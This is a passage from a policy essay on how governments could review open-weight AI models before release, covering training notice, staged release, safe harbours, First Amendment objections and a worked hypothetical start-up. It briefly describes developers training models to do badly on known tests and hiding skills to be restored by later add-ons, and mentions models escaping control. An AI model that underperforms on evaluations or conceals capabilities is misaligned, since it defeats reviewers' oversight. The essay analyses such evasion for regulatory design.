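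Developers of closed models have sometimes gone further and offered regulators access. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI was willing to let the Commission examine its latest model, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to the same for its Mythos system. The Commission wanted access so it could monitor the model's deployment and address security concerns. This was still possible after launch because OpenAI had kept the weights.

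## Review designs that narrow the gaps, and what they cost

With an open-weight model, a regulator has to learn of the release, test the model and settle any dispute before the weights come out, whereas the European Commission could wait until after launch with GPT-5.5. Lawmakers could close off several of the ways to avoid review, but each change would burden honest publishers and still leave some way to avoid it. Lawmakers could also give developers less reason to hurry by making review quicker and more predictable.

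### Notice when training begins

A developer that has to report a large training run cannot surprise the regulator months later by publishing the finished model, whether before a start date or without warning. The EU already requires such notice. The FRONTIER Act does not, although the House text counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a large enough model. Congress could therefore add a notice requirement with a short amendment.

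The paperwork would be light, since a developer has to estimate its computing needs anyway. Confidentiality would matter more, because rivals could learn from a leaked filing what a company was building and when it expected to finish.

A rule that covered only new training runs would miss models that were finished or nearly finished when lawmakers announced it. The developers of those models gain the most from rushing to release them, so the rule should also cover unreleased models and take effect on the day of the announcement, as China's registration duty did.

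A developer could understate its compute, or stop training just below the threshold and then improve the model with methods that use less compute, such as training it on a stronger model's answers. Regulators could check filings against the records of cloud companies that rent out computing power. Notice alone does not stop a release, so it helps only if the regulator uses the months it gains.

### Counting publication as deployment

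If the law treats publishing weights like launching a service, a developer gains no exemption by choosing open release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill that would prohibit deploying a covered model, "including open-source release", unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball lists open-weight release, hosted access and installation on a user's device as separate "distribution modes". A law with such a list could require a new check when a developer changed a model's mode, for instance by publishing the weights of a hosted model.

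A broad definition would burden ordinary research. A university group that sent weights to a colleague, or a company that gave them to an outside tester, might need clearance first. Lawmakers can exempt sharing for evaluation, as the FRONTIER Act does, but a developer could then call thousands of people evaluators. Weights can also leak from an honest limited release. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

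A narrower exception could cap the number of recipients and require them to protect the files. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that outsiders with risky early access to a model maintain security in proportion to the harm a leak could do.

### One capability threshold for open and closed models

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that they should still be subject to duties to reduce risk. Anthropic's framework would hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if open rivals faced the same review, but that does not affect whether the argument for equal treatment is sound.

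A common threshold would decide which models need review, but the reviewed models would not all get the same result. Suppose two models can both break into a company network. The closed one might pass because its owner blocks attack requests and closes abusive accounts. Testers would have to judge the open one without filters and after hostile retraining, and it might fail. The same threshold would therefore place a heavier burden on the open publisher.

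Developers could train a model to do badly on known tests. Reviewers could reduce this problem by retraining a copy of the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Developers could also publish a harmless model and later release a small add-on that restores the missing skill, which reviewers could make harder by counting add-ons from the same developer as part of the model.

A capability threshold also requires reliable tests. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves, or even to test cyber and weapons skills. Training compute is a cruder measure, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. A law could therefore use compute to decide who must give notice and capability to decide which models need a full review.

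### Continuing duties for models released earlier

Developers have less reason to rush out a model before the rules take effect if early releases also carry duties. But it is hard to find duties that the publisher of an open-weight model can still perform after release. Khan points out that incident reporting assumes the developer can observe the deployment, so in practice it leaves out open-weight models. Anthropic's framework would let an agency restrict access to models already in use, but this works only if someone still controls access.

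The publisher can still test an old model with newer methods, publish the results and warn software makers about the weaknesses the model exploits. A regulator has the most leverage over the publisher through the publisher's next model. One of the remedies Anthropic lists is a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects its violations. If the developer loses 5 for each month its next model is delayed, it would lose 10 from a two-month ban, more than the 8.5 that the developer in the earlier example gained by rushing.

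This remedy does little against a company that plans no further models, or against a shell company set up for one release. It could also be unfair to a developer that published in good faith years earlier. Lawmakers could avoid most of this unfairness by covering only models released after they announced the rule. Tax authorities often backdate a change to the day of its announcement for the same reason.

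### Counting affiliates and commissioned training together

Regulators could combine the revenue and spending of a whole corporate group, so that a large company could not escape a rule by publishing through a small subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act would combine them this way if its affiliate clause clearly covered directly owned subsidiaries. Bank supervisors similarly examine a banking group as a whole.

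An affiliate test based on control does not cover every arrangement. Suppose a large company pays $300 million of the $400 million cost of a start-up's training run, the start-up publishes the weights, and neither company controls the other. The affiliate test would treat the start-up as a small developer acting alone. A funding test would also count the large company as a developer, because it paid for more than half of the training.

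The funding test could discourage useful support. A cloud company that donated computing power to a university might become responsible for a model it had no say in, and would either stop donating or demand control over releases. Companies could also avoid the test by splitting the cost, for example with three of them each paying a third. A regulator could add their shares together, but that would also make more passive investors responsible.

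Ball's draft treats anyone who substantially modifies a model as the developer of the new version. That covers cases where a company trains a model and leaves a partner to finish it. Without a threshold for extra training, such as the EU's one-third rule, it would also cover thousands of hobbyists.

### Jurisdiction by market or effect

Even under a rule that covers every model offered in the country, as the EU's does, a developer can exclude the country in its licence while people there can still download the files. Regulators could refuse to recognise an exclusion unless the developer also blocked local downloads and asked the main sharing sites to do the same. Blocking would shut out lawful users, while a determined person could connect through another country or find another copy.

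Claiming wider authority can also be counterproductive. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad restrictions on models may drive companies to other jurisdictions, weaken their incentives to comply and leave officials knowing less about where models go.

A developer may shop for a lenient reviewer as well as a lenient country, as European device makers could. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections. Khan questions whether the United States needs private assessors, since government staff could directly test the models of about five leading laboratories.

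### Computing power, hosting and commercial use

Khawam argues that export controls can work even for open-weight models if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. This suggests focusing controls on chips, data centres and the companies that run models for others. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee models, advanced chips and rented computing together.

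Data centre operators could report very large training runs, which would expose developers that failed to give notice. This would put almost no burden on small publishers, because they never train at that scale. A large developer could avoid the reports by splitting its work among several providers or by renting machines abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did to get access to Nvidia chips.

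Duties on hosting companies would cover models from any country. The Manhattan Institute paper names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the firms that can offer Chinese open models. These hosts could watch for attacks and cut off abusive accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. Even critics of export controls see some promise in this approach. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the United States should abandon controls that fail, and that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

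A host has paying customers, so identity checks would not change its business much. Applying the same checks to downloads would be much more disruptive. An article in Just Security argues that making open-weight developers verify their users would destroy the core of open access, and favours judging models one by one. Duties on hosts would not affect people who run a model on their own machines. The largest models need expensive equipment, which limits that group, but compressed versions need less.

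Governments could also bar banks, hospitals or public agencies from using unreviewed models. This would most affect developers that sell support or related services, and would hardly affect criminals or developers seeking prestige.

### Making review cheaper to wait for

In the earlier calculation, publishing an unfinished model immediately was worth 80, while waiting for review was worth only 71.5. The same formula can estimate how much different changes to the review could help, though the size of each change is an assumption.

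| Change to the review | Assumed effect | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.5 |
| Simpler paperwork | Cost of paperwork falls from 5 to 1 | 75.5 |
| Fixed review period | Cost of delay falls from 10 to 5 | 75.75 |
| Published criteria | Chance of refusal falls from 15% to 5% | 80.5 |
| Staged release | Cost of delay falls to 2, and a refused developer still earns 50 from hosted access | 85.8 |

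Publishing the review criteria reduces refusals without lowering the standard, because developers can find and fix faults before applying. Staged release helps most in this example because a refusal blocks only the release of the weights, so the developer can still sell access.

### Fixed periods and late reviewers

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would require the government to evaluate the most capable models before release, by a fixed deadline. The evaluator could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release without penalty. This protects developers from a slow regulator, but Khan objects that it also makes the rule weakest when the evaluator is busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for the evaluator, and Khan expects specialists' pay and secure computing to be the main constraints.

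Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. The case for an extension is stronger for open weights than for hosted models, because testers can finish a late review of a hosted model after launch. A rule could therefore let the hosted service open on time and hold back the weights for a single extension of, say, 30 days. The developer could then publish the weights, so an underfunded agency could not block open releases indefinitely.

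Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. In a 2008 study of American drug approvals, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that medicines approved just before the FDA's deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the finding. Developers might also all apply at once. Some might submit incomplete files, so the review period should start only when the regulator has a complete application.

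### Published criteria

Developers cannot prepare for a secret standard, as the American framework showed. But if a regulator published every test question, developers could train a model on the answers or conceal the skills being tested. A regulator could instead publish the dangers it tests for, its methods and the level of ability that counts as a failure, while keeping the questions secret. Some cyber and weapons tests may still need to be secret. This approach would be a small burden on legitimate publishers, although clear limits would also show developers how close to danger they could go.

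### Staged release

A developer can first offer the model as a hosted service, then give the weights to a limited group of researchers, and publish them last. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues against treating release as a simple choice between open and closed.

In June 2026 the American government applied staged release to closed models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions two weeks after blocking it. On the same day, according to Newsday (2026), OpenAI said it would temporarily limit GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Commerce Department then lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on condition that the company look for security risks, work with the government on protocols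 for future models and report malicious activity. A developer could not keep a promise to report malicious activity for weights that people had downloaded.

Staging also lets officials choose who gets a model first, which may favour large American companies over small firms and foreign researchers. Academic groups that need the weights would wait longest. A developer could comply but make the hosted stage too short for serious testing, so the rule would need to set a minimum length for it. UK AISI and CAISI completed a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its hosted launch, but a full review would take longer.

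### Safe harbours for small and academic developers

Most safe harbours depend on size. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that spent $1.2 billion a year and gave its models away could meet Anthropic's test but stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier because it had too little revenue. University laboratories would fall outside both.

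A developer's size is a good guide to whether it can afford compliance, but a small company could still create a dangerous model, for example by cheaply retraining a powerful open model for hacking. A safe harbour could excuse small developers from fees, audits and long reports while still requiring a short test of any model above the capability threshold. Khan adds that review could become a costly barrier for a start-up on the day it grows large enough to qualify. Phasing in the duties over a year would help, although a developer could use that year to publish its model's weights.

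The Manhattan Institute proposes a different kind of safe harbour for the largest laboratories, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return for that protection, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. A company that knew the date of its next open release would have less reason to rush, and users would get stronger American models. But the arrangement would work only if laboratories wanted antitrust protection enough to accept more copying, and officials would have to ensure that cooperation on security did not become an agreement to limit competition.

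Small projects can sometimes win changes without a general exemption. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a California law that required operating systems to collect users' ages. The law suited Apple and Microsoft, but volunteer projects based on Linux may have no central accounts. After open-source groups objected, legislators excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado adopted a similar approach. Slater concludes that duties should depend on what an actor actually knows and controls, but warns that small projects often lack the legal and technical expertise to argue for such changes.

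That principle supports light duties for a model's publisher after release, when it has little control over the model, and stronger duties for hosts. It does not support excusing the publisher from testing before release, when nobody else knows as much about the model or has as much control over it. A clause copied from the California law into a model review would exempt nearly all open-weight models.

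### Exempting models no stronger than those already public

Delaying a model achieves little if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one. An exemption in these cases, like the one in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, would spare many legitimate publishers the wait, but it would also reward whoever publishes first.

Suppose regulators score models from 0 to 100 for hacking skill, and the best public model scores 50. A company has three unreleased models, which score 55, 60 and 65, and a new rule will soon require review of any model that scores above the best public one. If the company publishes the 60 model the day before the rule begins, that model escapes review and the threshold rises to 60. The 55 model is then exempt too, as is any rival's model that scores 60 or less. Only the 65 model still needs review, whereas all three would if the company waited.

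A margin for small improvements would be worse. If a model could be 5% stronger than the best public one without review, five successive releases could raise the public level from 50 to almost 64 without any required testing.

When deciding how capable a model can be and still be exempt from review, regulators could count only models that had passed a review or were public before lawmakers announced the rule. Rushing out a model would then not raise the exemption limit for anyone, including its developer. This would put honest publishers at a disadvantage whenever an unreviewed foreign model was already as strong as theirs, because they would have to wait while their users downloaded the rival. A one-week check that the new model was no stronger than the foreign one would be a fair compromise.

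Two models with the same score may still pose different risks, because they may have different weaknesses, and a model that runs on a laptop can spread more widely than one that needs a data centre.

### An FDA for AI?

Some proposals go further and would make release unlawful until a regulator consents, as with new medicines. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025), which draws on aviation, nuclear power and medicine, proposes that regulators could check a model at several stages, including before training and before release. This is attractive for open weights because a regulator can refuse release while the refusal is still enforceable.

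Daniel Carpenter, who also helped develop the approval models described earlier, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They think that approval regulation, applied simplistically, would be a poor fit for advanced AI, for four reasons:

- **Product:** it is hard to define what the regulator is approving.
- **Uncertainty:** nobody can yet put reliable odds on many of the harms.
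- **Spread:** risks may pass from one system or user to others.
- **Shared work:** different companies train, adapt and deploy the same model.

Open weights make several of these problems harder because anyone can retrain a published model, whereas a drug company cannot turn an approved medicine into a different drug after sale. Reviewers could address this by testing modified copies and by approving each release rather than the model in general. They cannot test every later version, though, so approval would show only that known methods of modification had not produced a serious danger.

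A stronger objection is that regulators cannot yet test for some dangers. The FDA can require a drug trial because doctors can identify and count heart attacks, but there is no comparable trial for whether a model might one day escape its developer's control. A regulator might therefore refuse harmless models or approve dangerous ones with unjustified confidence. Carpenter and Ezell recommend first learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving tests. A government could begin with notice and mandatory testing, then add a power to refuse models only for dangers it can measure, such as hacking skill. Under this approach, however, a developer could lawfully publish a model whose most serious danger nobody yet knew how to test for.

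Such a scheme would also be slow to set up. Mark and Scher expect American courts to require a new law from Congress before an agency could run it, and they warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The long public debate before an agency gained approval power would give developers plenty of time to release their weights.

### The speech objection

An American approval rule would also face a First Amendment challenge. The three encryption lawsuits did not settle whether the government may require a licence to publish code, and legal scholars disagree about how those cases apply to weights.

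Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written during the debate over a 2024 California bill, similarly argues that people don't write weights and can't read them. It adds that the bill restricted weights because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions on code. Its co-authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, and they accepted that a state could go too far, for instance by rejecting every safety certificate without reading it.

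Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to the strongest protection, strict scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Restrictions that don't depend on what the speech says usually face an easier test, intermediate scrutiny.

Mark and Scher think courts will probably not protect weights, but they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will. They also think a licensing scheme could survive strict scrutiny. They cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on material support for terrorist groups without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. By that reasoning, a court might more readily accept limits on a model that helps people make biological weapons than limits based on a speculative risk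 of losing control of a model.

Lawmakers who follow Vagle's advice to build in speech protections regardless could start from four safeguards that, according to Mark and Scher, courts have required when officials license speech:

| Safeguard | Review design that would provide it | Design that would endanger it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Published criteria | Secret threshold score |
| Prompt decision | Fixed period with one extension | Review without a time limit |
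| Access to a court | Fast appeal after a refusal | No appeal until a long order ends |
| Burden on the government | Officials must show the danger | Developer must prove that the model is safe |

Clear standards and prompt decisions also make waiting less burdensome, so protecting speech and discouraging rushed releases mostly require the same design. The two goals conflict over the burden of proof. Drug companies have to show that their medicines are safe, and a scheme that required the same of AI developers would be stricter but more vulnerable in court. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary when a developer seeks a hearing on an emergency order, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

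Even disclosure rules can raise speech questions. The AI company xAI challenged a California law on the disclosure of AI training data as compelled speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, but LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that the judge still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win later. An appeal is pending. If xAI succeeds, lawmakers may also have to justify notices and transparency reports more carefully.

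### Certifying countries

A developer that faces a separate review in every country has good reason to pick the easiest one. Mutual recognition of tests would let a single review open several markets. The EU's experience with medicines suggests this works only if countries have similar standards and a company that faces an objection cannot quietly withdraw and keep its approvals elsewhere.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a wider scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Countries would set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to show that it oversaw its own developers to an agreed standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization works similarly, auditing countries' oversight of aviation while leaving airlines to national regulators.

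Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country and refuse to export advanced chips to that country. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to adopt both measures to keep its certificate. A developer would then gain little from moving to a lax country, since it would have trouble buying chips and its customers would have trouble exporting their products. Honest publishers would pay for one review, but those in uncertified countries could lose markets because of their governments' choices.

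The trade measures work better against hosted services and physical products than against published weights. No shipment crosses a border when someone downloads a model, and a customs officer cannot tell whether a factory used it to design a part. The threat to cut off chip supplies is stronger because it applies before training, but it weakens as a country learns to make its own chips.

Countries that did not join would therefore limit what the scheme could achieve. If China stayed out, the scheme would not cover most of the strongest open models. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. Rules on closed models face the same pressure. The American block on Anthropic's two models lasted less than three weeks, and *Why Washington’s AI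 Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that it was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. An agreement between the United States and China that covered only tests for the most dangerous abilities might do more than a detailed one that China refused to sign.

### One release under a weak design and a repaired one

Rowan, an imaginary American start-up, earns $40 million a year, and its parent company earns $8 billion. Rowan plans an open-weight model called Plover, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. In March the government announces a review that will begin on January 1.

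The weak design covers closed models from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, excluding their parent companies' revenue. Its criteria are secret, and it exempts models released before January and any model no stronger than a public one. The repaired design covers both open and closed models and counts the parent company's revenue. From the day of the announcement, developers must give notice of large models and have them tested before release. The regulator has 30 days for the first test of each model and can extend this once. For the exemption, new models are compared only with reviewed models and those already public in March.

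| Month | Weak design | Repaired design |
|---|---|---|
| May | Rowan starts training and tells nobody | Rowan gives notice, and the regulator reserves testers |
| October | Training ends | Testers receive Plover, and Rowan opens a hosted service with safeguards |
| November | Rowan publishes the weights, and officials learn of it from the news | Testers report that a retrained copy completes a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts |
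| December | A rival's closed model becomes exempt because it is no stronger than Plover | Rowan prepares a weaker open version from an earlier stage of training, leaving out material on attacks |
| January | Independent testers discover the danger, and Rowan deletes its files, but copies remain | The weaker version passes a two-week check, and Rowan publishes it |

Under the weak design, Rowan broke no law. It qualified for three exemptions, based on size, date and form of release, and any one of them would have been enough.

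Under the repaired design, Rowan loses about two months and some of the model's programming skill, which depends on much of the same knowledge as hacking. Researchers get less useful weights than they would have had in November. Rowan can still sell hosted access to the stronger version, so it keeps part of its income.

In April a laboratory in a country without such a review publishes an open model as capable as the original Plover. Some of Rowan's customers switch to it, and attackers can download it too. By then software makers have had five months to fix the weaknesses that the November test revealed.
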